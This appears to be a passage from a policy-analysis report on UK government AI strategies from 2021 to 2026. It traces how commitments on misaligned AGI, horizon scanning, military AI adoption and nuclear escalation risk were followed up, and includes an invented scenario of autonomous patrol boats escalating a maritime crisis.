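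The National AI Strategy then returns to the near term. It states that full AGI would transform almost every part of life, but that AI could cause many difficulties much sooner, "long before any system 'wakes up'", just as the car and the internet changed society. The quoted phrase is a slip, because it suggests that the danger begins when a machine becomes conscious. In Russell's account, consciousness is irrelevant, and a system needs only to be good at pursuing the wrong aim to be dangerous.

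At the end of the passage, the government wrote that decisions about AI would shape "the future of humanity", including whether AI would serve peace or war, and democracies or authoritarian regimes. Both examples concern what people do with AI, so the passage moves in a few lines from misaligned systems to hostile states. The government also accepted a responsibility to look at both "the extreme risks that could be made real with AGI" and the current "dual-use threats", meaning harmful uses of civilian technology.

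The other passage comes at the end of the chapter on governance, under the heading "AI risk, safety, and long-term development". It opens with the strategy's plainest statement on the subject, that the government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the "unforeseeable changes" it would mean for Britain and the world. It then lists current dangers, including deepfakes, disinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on infrastructure. The government promises to protect the country both from "bad actors using AI" and from unsafe future versions of AI itself. The passage distinguishes hostile use from loss of control more clearly than the Integrated Review does.

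The last promise in the passage is the reason the strategy matters to security policy. Under it, officials at the centre of government, together with the security departments and agencies, would "consider narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue". The strategy does not make clear whether "consider" means that officials would treat AI as a top-level issue from then on or that they would discuss whether it was one.

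Neither passage says how likely AGI is, when it might arrive or how a misaligned system would do harm. The only hint of timing is "long term".

### The promises and their owners

The government made its promises on safety and security in three places that do not match: the text of the governance chapter, a list of ten actions at the end of that chapter, and a table of key actions near the front with deadlines of three months, six months, or twelve months "and beyond". A promise to set up "horizon scanning" (a regular search for early signs of change) appears in the table but not in the list. The Office for AI's task of coordinating work on long-term risk appears in the list but not in the table, so it has no deadline. In the table, the work on catastrophic risks is meant to find out how to "mitigate" them, while in the list it is meant to "anticipate and prevent" them.

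| Promise | Named owner | Deadline | Public trace by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate the assessment of long-term AI safety and risks | Office for AI | None | None |
| Monitor progress in AI more precisely and promptly | "The government" | None | None |
| Set up horizon scanning on AI safety | None | March 2022 | None |
| Use the National Security and Investment Act against "concerning actors" | "The government" | 12 months and beyond | In force from January 2022 |
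| Review the approach to emerging technologies | The planned National Resilience Strategy | None | Resilience Framework, December 2022 |
| Set out how the MOD develops and uses AI | MOD | December 2021 | Published June 2022 |
| Support safety through research on AI theory | National AI Research and Innovation Programme | 12 months and beyond | Unclear |
| Learn how to prevent catastrophic risks, with security officials, the MOD and researchers | None | 12 months and beyond | None |
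| Consider narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue | "Central government" | None | None |

The Office for AI was an odd choice to assess extreme risks. The UK Government had created it to lead on AI policy and serve as the secretariat of the AI Council, and now made it responsible for delivering the whole strategy, which mainly aimed to speed up AI adoption. On long-term risk, its job was to "coordinate" processes, including an evaluation of the government's technical expertise. This depended on other departments taking part, and the strategy gave the Office no budget or reporting date for the task.

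### What had happened by the end of 2022

The government had said that detailed and measurable plans would follow before the end of 2021. Tom Rodden, then chief scientific adviser at the culture department, said an Action Plan would come after the Spending Review and would include "the level of investment in AI". The UK Government's *National AI Strategy – AI Action Plan* (2022) appeared on 18 July 2022, ten months after the strategy. It gives many separate sums but no total for future AI spending.

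The plan reports on some of the security promises. The National Security and Investment Act was now in force and covered companies developing AI. The MOD had published both its strategy and its policy on safe and responsible use, about six months late. The culture department had begun a review of the country's computing needs.

The Action Plan does not mention AGI, misaligned AI, horizon scanning, catastrophic risk or the assessment of long-term safety, either in its account of the past year or in its priorities for the next. Lack of space does not explain these omissions, since the plan includes a crop map of England and a £0.5 million top-up for research with the United States. It also does not name the research programme that was supposed to help safety through AI theory, although the government said it would strengthen academic work on "fundamental AI".

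Some of the gaps may have innocent explanations. The work on catastrophic risks was due in twelve months "and beyond", so it was not yet late in July 2022. Work with the intelligence agencies might have been classified. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Dame Muffy Calder, a computer scientist with an oversight role in national security, called the approach to AI in some of those organisations "quite advanced" and quite different from the rest of government. Her evidence gives that possibility some support, but she did not say whether the approach extended to AGI. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the gap in horizon scanning, because the government had listed that work among ordinary civilian actions. Its deadline had also passed four months before the Action Plan came out.

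On the same day as the Action Plan, the government published its first detailed proposals for regulating AI. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) asked regulators to concentrate on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". Ministers wanted to stop regulators from burdening companies because of dangers that nobody had demonstrated. This also meant regulators should give little attention to misaligned AGI, which was hypothetical in 2022. The paper mentions future risks from widespread use of AI and the need to encourage developers to make systems safe and robust, but it contains no plan for the extreme risks that the government had accepted responsibility ten months earlier for examining.

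After the government repeated this wording in its 2023 White Paper, Lord Lipsey explained the flaw in it to the same Lords committee. He said that a risk has two dimensions, probability and seriousness, and that a meteor that could wipe out life on earth is worth worrying about even though it is very unlikely to come. Officials who keep the national risk assessment use both dimensions. "Hypothetical or low" does not separate them, so it groups an unlikely catastrophe with a minor nuisance.

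The clearest evidence about the missing promises came in February 2023, when an MP asked what assessment the government had made of the safety of "human-level machine learning systems" and what it was doing to support research on AI safety. The minister Paul Scully (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer for the technology department, mentioned no assessment. He replied that the coming approach to regulation would "look for ways to ensure effective horizon scanning" of immediate and long-term risks. The government had promised to have that function running by March 2022, but eleven months after the deadline he described it as something still to be arranged. He also did not mention the 2021 strategy's commitments on long-term safety, although they were the obvious answer to the question.

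On safety research, Scully pointed to £8.5 million from the Arts and Humanities Research Council for work "towards safe and ethical AI". The Action Plan describes this as a programme on AI ethics and regulation, run with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. Such work can be valuable, but it is different from technical research into how to make a highly capable system do what its makers intend.

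Later in 2023, before the Bletchley summit, a minister told UK Parliament that the department had "now established" a central function to identify, measure and monitor existing and emerging AI risks. This looks like the monitoring promised in 2021, but the minister presented it as a step in implementing the 2023 White Paper, and the word "now" implies that nothing equivalent existed before.

### How researchers and critics read it

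Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge that studied threats to humanity, quickly responded to the passages in a joint statement. They said the government was "taking a leadership position" by recognising its duty to anticipate and manage the risks of a transformative technology. They listed horizon scanning, monitoring of progress, safety research and computing power for academics as important commitments, and offered to help. Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned against talk of an AI race three years earlier, but the statement does not criticise the "superpower" language. He may have thought a public commitment on safety mattered more than arguing about tone.

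Their praise was conditional on the government funding its commitments in that autumn's Spending Review. Employers also asked for funding, but for different reasons. The CBI (2021), which represents British business, wanted more spending on research and development in general, and called the Spending Review "a perfect chance to match rhetoric with action". The Action Plan of the following July reports new money for scholarships, fellowships and research centres, but none for assessing long-term risk.

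The reaction was warmer still on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many users worry about risks from AI. In the thread *UK's new 10-year National AI Strategy released today*, one commenter was impressed and surprised by the quality of the advice the government had evidently received. Another was pleased to see AGI safety and catastrophic risks on the agenda. The thread is a small sample, with only seven comments, some about the layout of the PDF, but it suggests that people who followed the subject closely had assumed no government would write such a document.

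A year later, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank on extreme risks, was still asking for basic measures in its evidence to a Commons inquiry that opened in October 2022. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, CLTR wrote that Britain was well placed to become a world leader in managing extreme risks from AI. It recommended building more expertise around the regulators, being ready to regulate across sectors and in advance as AI grew more capable, and working with other countries on shared risks. The strategy's own commitments would have supplied at least some of that expertise if officials had carried them out.

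Reviewers of the whole strategy paid more attention to its plans for business. *Innovation and opportunity*, an academic review by Kazim, Almeida and colleagues (2021), argued that the strategy was best read as a "signalling" document that set out a vision of innovation and opportunity, with a framework for trust that served the same ends. A shorter article of the same title, by members of the team in the Global Legal Post, criticised the strategy for leaving open who would be liable when AI caused harm. The Institute for the Future of Work's *IFOW responds to UK Government AI Strategy* (2021) welcomed the proposed hub for technical standards but wanted an overarching system of accountability.

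If the strategy was mainly a signal, the AGI passages may have been one too, meant to attract researchers and companies who cared about safety to Britain. That would explain why the passages are firmly worded but backed by few concrete arrangements. This is only a guess, because the government has not said who drafted the passages or why.

### How much weight the words carried

The passages show that officials in Whitehall knew of the idea of misaligned AGI, and could write about it in a command paper, fourteen months before ChatGPT. They had read some of the relevant research and could distinguish a dangerous user from a dangerous system, and no department or minister stopped them from publishing. The Integrated Review had left the subject out six months earlier, probably more because of who wrote it and what they were asked to do than because of any taboo.

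The strategy's words had little institutional backing, at least in public. Of the nine promises in the table above, officials most clearly kept those on the use of the investment law and the MOD's statement. Each had a department with staff and its own reasons to act, and the government had begun both before it published the strategy. The investment law deals with hostile buyers, not with a misaligned system built by a friendly company. The promises that concerned AGI most directly were assigned to a coordinator without a budget, to "central government", or to nobody.

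The strategy is also a weak case of securitisation, despite the phrase "top-level security issue". The government claimed none of the special powers that Wæver associates with security language, asked Parliament for nothing and set no rules aside. The strategy fails Floyd's test too, since there is no public sign that anyone acted differently because of the AGI risk before 2023. Minutes of the National Security Council or the Office for AI's internal papers could change this judgement.

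If anything displaced the long-term work on AGI, the papers of 2022 suggest it was the strategy's own economic ambition. The Action Plan is about scholarships, start-ups and public services, and the regulation paper of the same day warned against focusing on hypothetical risks because ministers feared discouraging innovation. The diversion reading predicts instead that the pursuit of military advantage crowded out the promises on AGI. The security departments may have neglected general AI too, but the public record of this strategy cannot show whether they did.

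Dame Wendy Hall's evidence to the Lords committee makes it harder to treat the strategy as the origin of the government's 2023 turn to AI safety. Hall, a computer scientist, had co-chaired the 2017 review of the AI industry and sat on the AI Council, which advised the Office for AI as it wrote the strategy. By October 2023 the government had disbanded the Council, and she could not say whether there was "a functioning AI strategy". She had heard that the Office for AI was much larger and was working largely on the summit. She thought the 2021 strategy was good, and worried that the new focus on safety was pulling the government away from its main aims, such as skills. Hall had been close to the drafting, but she evidently did not regard the AGI passages as central to the strategy, and she saw the turn to safety as a change of course. However, she did not discuss those passages, and the officials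 who wrote them might have remembered them differently.

In January 2026, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government said, much as it had in 2021, that the possibility of AGI "must be taken seriously". It could now name a body responsible for building the evidence, the AI Security Institute, whose work includes loss of control over autonomous systems. When an MP asked that February how departments were coordinating their preparations for a loss of control, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also referred to the Institute and its research.

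## The Defence Command Paper and the Defence AI Strategy: adopting AI for military advantage

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) promised an AI strategy in March 2021, in a three-paragraph box in its Defence Command Paper, *Defence in a competitive age*. The National AI Strategy set a deadline for that strategy six months later. The Defence Command Paper says that future conflicts "may be won or lost" on the speed and effectiveness of the AI each side uses. It gives no evidence for this claim, which the MOD quoted again in 2022. Elsewhere, the paper cites recent fighting in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh as examples of cheap equipment challenging expensive air defences and armour, but it does not connect either war with AI.

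The MOD expected AI to speed up decisions, give its forces greater reach and numbers, take people out of dangerous jobs and save money. A new AI centre, also promised in the Integrated Review, would speed up AI's adoption "from the battlespace to the back office". The Defence Command Paper's box on AI named only one danger, the unscrupulous use of AI by others.

### What the money was for, and what the forces gave up

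With the increase from the 2020 Spending Review, the defence budget came to £188 billion over four years. At least £6.6 billion of this was for research and development, which had to cover every field, including drone swarms, space, cyberspace and directed energy weapons such as lasers. Spread evenly, that was about £1.65 billion a year, compared with roughly £1.1 billion of government spending on defence research in 2020. The MOD gave no separate figure for AI. The closest was over £60 million for a programme on new methods of testing equipment, which was to consider AI alongside novel weapons, simulations and space systems.

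Ben Wallace, the defence secretary, presented the plan as exchanging old capabilities for new ones. In his foreword, he warned against both keeping outdated equipment out of sentiment and cutting proven forces "on the promise of novelty". The Army would cut its full-time trained strength from 76,000 to 72,500 by 2025. It would also upgrade 148 tanks and retire the rest. The Royal Navy would retire two of its oldest frigates, and the Royal Air Force its Hercules transport aircraft and earliest Typhoon fighters.

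Much of the new money went on frigates, armoured vehicles and aircraft with crews, but in a few cases machines did replace crews. The Navy, for instance, planned to retire its minehunting ships as automated systems came into service. More generally, the MOD expected its strength to depend more on automation and information technology than on numbers of people or platforms. A smaller force would therefore need the new technology to arrive on time. The plan for early-warning aircraft already contained a gap, because the old fleet would retire in 2021 and its replacement was due in 2023.

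### The argument for speed

The MOD published the Defence AI Strategy on 15 June 2022, less than four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the foreword, Wallace complained that people "all too often" spoke of AI as a potential threat. He accepted that AI was a threat in the hands of adversaries, but asked readers to think of the devices at home that already used it. This comparison is of little help with weapons, because failures in household devices are rarely fatal.

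The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) argued that it had to develop, test and deploy algorithms faster than its adversaries, and that its staff had to be ready to "tolerate increased risk". It said that rivals were investing heavily in AI. New technologies were producing huge volumes of data, while swarms of drones, high-speed weapons and cyber attacks left commanders less time to understand it, and many attacks would call for a response "at machine speed". The MOD also considered the spread of AI "irresistible", so a country that held back would fall behind without stopping it.

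The argument about shrinking decision times is strongest where attacks are fast. A warship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and navies have used automatic defences for decades. The argument is much weaker for recruitment or maintenance, yet the MOD used the same urgent language for these as for weapons. Its claim that adoption is irresistible is also hard to reconcile with a later chapter, which says that AI's "forms, uses and impacts are not pre-determined". If that is true, governments have some choice about which military uses to hurry and which to delay.

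The argument also conflates how fast a system reacts with how fast the MOD buys it. The MOD could test a missile defence system for five years and still have one that responds in time. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, gave the best reason for linking the two in evidence to the House of Commons Defence Committee inquiry that led to *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025). He said that battlefield drones last only a few weeks before the enemy learns to defeat them, so their users have to keep changing them. This is a good argument for updating drone software quickly, but it does not apply to every military use of AI.

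### Four objectives, and AI Now and AI Next

The MOD set itself four objectives: to become "AI ready", to adopt AI "at pace and scale", to strengthen the British companies and universities working on defence AI, and to influence how the rest of the world develops the technology.

Becoming "AI ready" mainly meant better data, computing and skills. The MOD admitted that its staff too often kept data in separate stores, labelled it badly or threw it away. It promised cloud computing for Secret material by the end of 2022 and for more sensitive material by 2024. All senior leaders would have to learn the basics of AI, and the MOD would consider paying specialists more. It offered companies more access to its data, computers and test facilities. The international objective covered standards, export controls and the protection of British technology. Under the same objective, the MOD mentioned existential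 risk and promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control.

For the adoption objective, the MOD divided AI into AI Now and AI Next. AI Now means mature techniques that need little or no adaptation for military use, such as software that predicts when a vehicle will need repair or helps to manage finances. Local teams were to choose and buy these systems themselves. In one existing project, Spotter, intelligence staff had trained a program to find particular objects in classified satellite images, so that it could monitor a site day and night and alert analysts to important changes.

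AI Next means research that may not work but could provide a "decisive war-fighting edge" if it does. Because the technical and policy risks were higher than for AI Now, the MOD expected to run this work centrally, at least at first, through its science programme. It planned to buy most AI Now systems on the world market, but thought AI Next might need a secure supply within Britain. The Integrated Review had not said whether its own-collaborate-access framework called for owning AI, sharing it or buying it. The MOD answered that this depended on the component, and promised to work out which belonged in each group.

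The Strategy contains more information about other countries' spending than about Britain's. It cites a one-year American budget request of $800 million for AI and $1.7 billion for autonomy, a German plan worth €3 billion and a French one worth €1.5 billion. The MOD reported over 200 research programmes of its own but gave no total cost.

### People, machines and who was in charge

The MOD's default approach to AI was human-machine teaming. A machine would sort through large amounts of data quickly, while a person would weigh incomplete evidence, apply values and remain accountable. The MOD expected the combination to do better than either alone, and also had legal and ethical reasons for keeping people involved.

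Human-machine teaming is easier to imagine when an analyst has an hour to study a satellite image than when an attack requires a response within seconds. At that speed, a person can set limits in advance or watch the system work, but can't consider each case. The MOD did not settle how to reconcile teaming with responses at machine speed. It wrote that the right level of human control would vary with the system's design, its mission and the circumstances.

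AI in defence would have "no single overall owner". Two small bodies would jointly keep the work coherent. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, at the MOD's head office, wrote policy on matters such as ethics and acceptable risk on behalf of the ministry's second most senior civil servant. The Defence AI Centre dealt with technical questions. It brought together staff from the MOD's digital organisation, its science laboratory and its procurement agency, and began limited operations in April 2022. Its job was to promote AI, run projects that several services needed, and provide shared tools and advice.

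The Army, Navy, Air Force and other budget holders, rather than these two bodies, still controlled most of the buying. The policy unit also had two roles that could conflict. The MOD had created it in 2018 to help the department adopt AI quickly, and now also relied on it to set risk thresholds. The Office for AI was in a similar position on the civilian side.

### What happened at Spring Storm

The Strategy's clearest example of soldiers using AI is Exercise Spring Storm, an annual exercise in Estonia, where Britain leads a NATO battlegroup. In May 2021, British soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried out a machine-learning program there that the Army had developed with industry to help plan operations.

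Before a brigade moves, its staff must study the terrain and their wider surroundings and make a plan, which takes time. At Spring Storm, the program did part of this work by processing data on the terrain and surrounding environment and giving planners the results. Commanders still made the decisions. The program's developers had used supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled. It could run on a remote cloud service or independently, which would matter if an enemy cut the brigade's communications.

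According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the program greatly reduced planning time, and its results were as good as the human team's or better. This is encouraging, but the MOD gave no figures for the hours saved or the number of plans the Army compared, and did not say who judged their quality. It also did not mention anyone trying to deceive the system, as a real enemy would.

The MOD described Spring Storm as the first use of AI on a British Army operation, although by its own account this was a trial during an exercise. It also called the trial one of the first steps towards "machine-speed command and control". The program analysed terrain quickly, which is useful to a commander but far short of directing a battle.

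### General AI at the edge of the plan

Two diagrams in the Strategy show how far ahead the MOD was planning. One sets out five levels of autonomy. At the first, a person operates the machine, and at the second, the machine assists the operator. At the third, it carries out set tasks that the operator starts. At the fourth, it performs an action the operator has chosen, under supervision and in specified conditions. At the fifth, "highly autonomous", it makes independent decisions within goals that people have defined. The diagram also shows which technologies support each level. Narrow AI starts at the third, and "general AI" appears only at the fifth.

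The Defence AI Strategy apparently treats general AI as a way to give machines more independence, but autonomy and generality are different properties. A ship's missile defence system does one job and can do it with almost no human involvement, while a chatbot can attempt many tasks but acts only when prompted. ChatGPT, released five months after the Strategy, was fairly general but not very autonomous, a combination with no obvious place in the diagram. The diagram's top level also assumes that the machine keeps to human-defined goals, which a misaligned system would not do.

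The other diagram is a roadmap of the technologies that the MOD expected to use, and it does not include general AI. It spreads outwards from AI Now to AI Next in three sectors. One covers AI that runs on sensors and other equipment in the field. Another covers trustworthy AI, including systems that recognise their own uncertainty or hand control back to a person smoothly. The third, "broad AI", begins with narrow AI and moves on to meta-learning, in which a system becomes better at learning new tasks, and to "machine common sense".

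The MOD did not define broad AI, but researchers generally use the term for systems that can handle a range of related tasks without matching the full breadth of human ability. The roadmap has no dates, and the MOD warned of "significant uncertainty" about when the technologies would mature. The MOD recognised the idea of general AI but left it off the roadmap and had no plan for its arrival. Leaving it off was reasonable for a document meant to guide research and buying, because nobody knew how to build it.

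The roadmap soon became outdated. Faculty, a British AI company, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that progress in large language models had made some of the Strategy's key assumptions obsolete. Palantir, an American company that sells data software to armed forces, said that other militaries and private firms were already using several capabilities that the MOD had classed as AI Next. It added that within 18 months the war in Ukraine had proved the value of AI in planning operations, which the MOD had placed even later in the roadmap. Both companies would gain from persuading the MOD that it was behind, but the success of ChatGPT bears out Faculty's claim about language models.

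### Russia, China and armed groups

The UK Ministry of Defence described threats from AI as "not a hypothetical future but the here and now", though its examples do not fully support this claim.

The MOD cited open-source analysis suggesting that Russia was prioritising AI for command, electronic warfare, cyber operations and uncrewed vehicles. The main example was the S-70 Okhotnik, a 25-ton jet drone with stealth features that had been in flight tests since 2019. Russia claimed that the aircraft had some artificial intelligence and might enter service as early as 2025. The MOD was right to report these as Russian claims, because a country's promotion of its own weapons is poor evidence of what they can do.

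China appears mainly as an economic and scientific rival. The MOD judged that the United States led the world in AI but that China had become world-class in many respects, including the training of specialists. It was most worried about China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian and military research so closely that a British university or company could unintentionally help the Chinese armed forces. The Strategy's case studies of threats include no Chinese weapon. The MOD's proposed remedies, such as screening investments, checking foreign researchers and controlling exports, are meant to limit technology transfer.

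The MOD's example of an armed group was the Houthi movement in Yemen. In 2017 Houthi forces badly damaged a Saudi frigate with an uncrewed boat full of explosives, probably a converted fishing skiff. They later attacked ships up to 1,000 kilometres away. The MOD acknowledged that such craft might only follow satellite navigation to a fixed point, so the attack may not have involved AI. But it feared that the spread of AI would allow such groups to build far more dangerous weapons.

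The account of cyber threats also mostly describes what AI could do, such as find and exploit weaknesses faster than human defenders can respond. The MOD had little evidence for this forecast in 2022, but it was right about an important danger. By the autumn of 2026, governments in several countries were reporting a sharp rise in attacks by people using AI agents.

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London who advised the Defence Committee, has taken a calmer view of Britain's rivals. He judged that Russia's forces had performed badly in Ukraine and shown little sign of advanced computing, and that corruption, shortages of skills and equipment, and central planning were holding China back. He also observed that analysts tend to assume the worst about adversaries. They may have good reason to, because underestimating an enemy can do a country more harm than overestimating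 one, but the habit makes the argument for moving quickly sound more certain than the evidence allows.

Payne was optimistic about British science but less so about the armed forces' ability to use it. He thought Britain was very well placed, with DeepMind, strong universities and a long record in computing. The services were experimenting energetically with drones, robots and uncrewed submarines, but the trials were small, and the equipment they fielded was far behind the best research. New organisations overlapped, and Britain was trying to pay for new technology while keeping nearly every kind of conventional force. It also had no technology giant of its own, while the United States was spending about $130 billion a year on defence research.

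He also doubted that numbers alone would solve the problem. Senior officers had talked of an army with 30,000 robots, but an enemy who found a flaw shared by all the machines could defeat them together. He thought the war in Ukraine supported both sides of the debate, since drones and automated analysis mattered, but so did artillery and rockets designed decades ago. He saw keeping up with the United States as one of Britain's two hardest tasks. The need to keep up with an ally is a reason for investment and close cooperation, but it is less urgent than a threat from an enemy.

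### What the MOD delivered

The Ministry of Defence gave its organisations six months to respond formally to the Strategy and promised an annual check on progress. In July 2023 it published another Command Paper, *Defence's response to a more contested and volatile world*. Ministers wrote in the foreword that they had not planned to issue one so soon. They promised "ambitious targets" for being AI ready by 2025.

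In January 2025, the House of Commons Defence Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, judged the Strategy's aims broadly right but found a "say-do gap" at the MOD. Ministers and officers talked about AI as a technology that would transform warfare, while the department still treated it as a novelty. Keith Dear, a former RAF officer, told the inquiry that speeches rarely included what the MOD wanted, how it would get it or by when. Companies therefore had more reason to prepare sales presentations than to build working systems.

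| Commitment in the Strategy | Due | Position when the committee reported |
|---|---|---|
| Formal responses from every part of defence | December 2022 | Unclear who had responded |
| An AI plan from each organisation, separate or within other plans | None | The Army had published a full one; the Navy had an unpublished roadmap |
| Cloud computing for Secret material | End of 2022 | Missed |
| A guide to possible uses of AI | None | Published in February 2024 |
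| An implementation plan | None | Written but not public |
| A refresh of the Strategy | June 2024 | No sign of one |

The Defence AI Centre was one of the more successful parts of the plan. It produced the guide to uses of AI and held an event to help small companies understand how to work with the MOD. Witnesses from industry welcomed it, and one from Palantir said it had made "significant strides". But the Centre's head was a one-star officer, equivalent to a brigadier, who had little power over the heads of the services. An industry body did not know whether the Centre could require anything of the services' own AI centres, and some witnesses were unsure where it was or whether it had a building.

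Witnesses disagreed about who should be responsible for AI in the MOD. One group of companies wanted a senior, named official in charge. Stringer thought this would lead to many conferences and little else, and that the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, should take responsibility. The committee agreed with him, and also recommended that the Centre have its own premises and that the MOD publish a plan with measurable steps.

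The committee assessed how well the MOD adopted AI, and left questions about the safe use of lethal systems to a recent House of Lords inquiry. Its findings still complicate the view that the language of security diverted the government from extreme risks to military advantage. The MOD assigned officials and organisations to adopting AI, which fits that view, but it set few deadlines and was slow to turn its trials into equipment that the forces used. If the MOD struggled to do what it most wanted, its inaction on more distant dangers may be due as much to difficulty carrying out its plans as to a preference for military capability.

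### The 2025 review and the missing refresh

Labour won the July 2024 general election and immediately ordered a Strategic Defence Review, led by Lord Robertson, a former NATO secretary-general. The review appeared in June 2025. Ministers endorsed all 62 of its recommendations and began work on them at once, according to a parliamentary answer archived in Beyond the Vote's *The Westminster lens* (2026).

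Recommendation 29 was for a protected Defence AI Investment Fund, which would address the lack of a visible budget in 2022. In an October 2025 answer, the Ministry of Defence (2025) reported "good progress" but put off announcing the fund's scope until the Defence Investment Plan, the spending programme due to follow the Review. The plan was slow to arrive, and on 15 June 2026, exactly four years after the Defence AI Strategy was published, an MP asked an urgent question, listed by UK Parliament (2026), about how the time taken to publish it was affecting the forces' ability to defend the country.

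The MOD had meanwhile held a "sprint", a short competition between AI projects. According to an answer from the Ministry of Defence (2026), the five shortlisted projects were a system for reasoning about decisions, AI for a digital network that links sensors to weapons, autonomous missions, cyber defence, and a foundation model for underwater sound. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The 2022 roadmap had not mentioned such models, so the MOD's plans had changed without a new edition of the Strategy.

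It is difficult to judge how much AI has reached the forces. In January 2026 the minister Luke Pollard said in another answer that the department had awarded two AI contracts since July 2024 (Ministry of Defence, 2026). He added that many other contracts included some AI, so the figure probably understates the amount of work. When an MP asked for the full scope of the cyber defence project, he declined to give it, saying that details of AI projects could reveal sensitive information about military systems (Ministry of Defence, *Electronic Warfare*, 2026).

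In 2022 the MOD promised to refresh the Strategy after two years, which would have been June 2024, a few weeks before the election. When the Defence Committee finished its report that December, the new government had not indicated that it would revise or replace the Strategy. It is unclear whether the MOD has produced a new edition since.

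## The Defence AI Strategy on extreme risk, escalation and nuclear weapons

The Defence AI Strategy committed the MOD to considering "extreme and even existential risks" that might arise from AI, both in its executive summary and in section 5.3, on future security policy. The Integrated Review had used such language about climate change and biodiversity loss, but not about AI. The Strategy was published fifteen months after the Review, and its main purpose was to get AI into the armed forces faster.

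In section 5.3, the UK Ministry of Defence gives examples of risks that are more familiar than existential ones. In extreme circumstances, automated disinformation might "overwhelm and paralyse" national decision-making. Shortages of computer chips might become strategically important. New weapons of mass destruction, or the use of AI inside nuclear systems, might undermine strategic stability. The Defence AI Strategy does not define existential risk, estimate how likely it is or describe how AI might cause it.

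These are mostly dangers of hostile use and escalation. None of the examples involves a misaligned system that its makers can't correct, although the National AI Strategy had described that danger nine months earlier. The drafters may have been thinking of a nuclear war that AI helped to start, which could threaten civilisation, but the wording is broad enough to include misaligned AI too.

Section 5.3 makes up just under 4% of the Strategy's text (about 5,100 of 134,650 characters), and roughly half of it concerns nuclear weapons and deterrence. It sets no deadlines for its promises and doesn't name who within the MOD is responsible for them, though for some it names a source of advice or a body outside the ministry.

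| Promise in section 5.3 | Body or method named |
|---|---|
| Consider extreme and existential risks | None |
| Adapt risk management to the uncertainty | None |
| Use knowledge of where AI is heading in wider strategy | Mainly the MOD's science programme, with outside experts |
| Help the centre of government understand AI's strategic effects | National Science and Technology Council and its supporting office; wargames and red teams |
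| Build the capacity to anticipate strategic risks | Allies, academics and civil society |
| Study how AI affects cyber, space and nuclear weapons together | None |
| Seek talks among nuclear states, and between them and others | None |
| Keep nuclear weapons under human political control | None |
| Devise new strategies against threats linked to AI | None |

The MOD's second most senior civil servant and the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff were to oversee work on the Strategy as a whole, and the MOD's head office was to check that other plans covered the full range of issues. But the MOD's four immediate priorities were better data, the Defence AI Centre, its policy on responsible AI, and technology roadmaps, none of which required officials to consider extreme risks.

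### How machines could start a crisis

The MOD's most concrete account of danger comes earlier in chapter 5, in a section on building confidence between states. The MOD expected armed forces to use more AI-enabled systems, operating at ever greater speed. Other countries might struggle to tell these systems apart from conventional forces, yet the systems might behave unexpectedly. Their owners might intend this behaviour, or it might result from interactions between systems or interference by an attacker. Some systems would malfunction, especially if armed forces compromised on safety "in the rush to field new battlefield capability". With fewer people involved, the threshold for conflict might change and violence might escalate.

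In an invented example of how these causes could combine, two countries, Northland and Southland, dispute a strait. Northland hears that Southland will soon deploy uncrewed patrol boats, so it brings its own into service a year early and cancels their winter trials. In January, ice forms on the sensors of one of Northland's boats. The software misclassifies spray as an obstacle, and the boat swerves at full speed toward a Southland frigate.

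The frigate's defence system classes the boat as an attacker and gives the captain twenty seconds to decide. The boat looks to him exactly like one that an officer is steering by radio, and he fires. Northland's other boats run a program that treats the loss of one boat as the start of an attack, so they spread out and switch on their targeting radars. No Northland officer ordered this, and the duty commander on shore suspects that Southland has hacked them. Southland's analysts see six boats manoeuvre together within two seconds and assume that a senior commander gave the order. Although neither government wanted a fight, four minutes into the incident the analysts advise Southland's government to bomb the boats' base before the boats can shoot.

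The cancelled trials caused the accident, and the systems acted too fast for anyone to investigate it. It was dangerous because each side mistook a machine's behaviour for a human decision. If Southland's government had known that the boats were acting without orders, it might have waited. The MOD wrote that in a crisis it could be important to know whether a system was using AI, and how much.

The MOD cited no real incident of this kind, so its account is a chain of plausible steps. It also recognised that AI might make crises safer through better modelling and better-informed decisions. A better classifier on the frigate, for instance, might have recognised a boat in trouble. The MOD did not try to judge whether AI would make crises safer or more dangerous overall.

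*UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Saltini, 2023) reviewed British writing on these questions for the European Leadership Network. It found that official papers explored AI's effects on strategic stability only superficially, while independent experts covered them in much more detail. Some of the experts worried about a "use it or lose it" situation, in which a state escalates because it fears that fast enemy systems will destroy its weapons first. Saltini also quotes the point that people tend to err individually and seldom in the same way twice, whereas many copies of an AI system could fail together and go on failing. Northland's boats could fail this way, since they all run the same program.

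### Codes of conduct and talks with adversaries

To reduce these risks, the MOD proposed to work with allies on codes of conduct and other confidence-building measures, which help states avoid misreading one another. Advance notice of military exercises is a common example. The MOD also proposed to share good practice on testing AI systems and on legal reviews of new weapons. It said it was "critical" to engage with potential adversaries and with countries that took a different approach to AI.

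The last proposal matters most, because a code among allies would not help Northland and Southland. The proposal also went further than the Integrated Review, which had no plan to talk to rivals about AI accidents. The MOD did not say which adversaries it meant, who would approach them or in what forum. Talks with Russia would have been hard to arrange so soon after it invaded Ukraine.

Even if a rival were willing to cooperate, trust would be a problem. A government that sends an autonomous boat to test its neighbour's reactions can blame the software, and an outsider can't easily tell whether it is lying. The MOD observed that power in AI is difficult to measure and monitor. It was open to new reporting or verification mechanisms for autonomous weapons, but did not explain how they might work.

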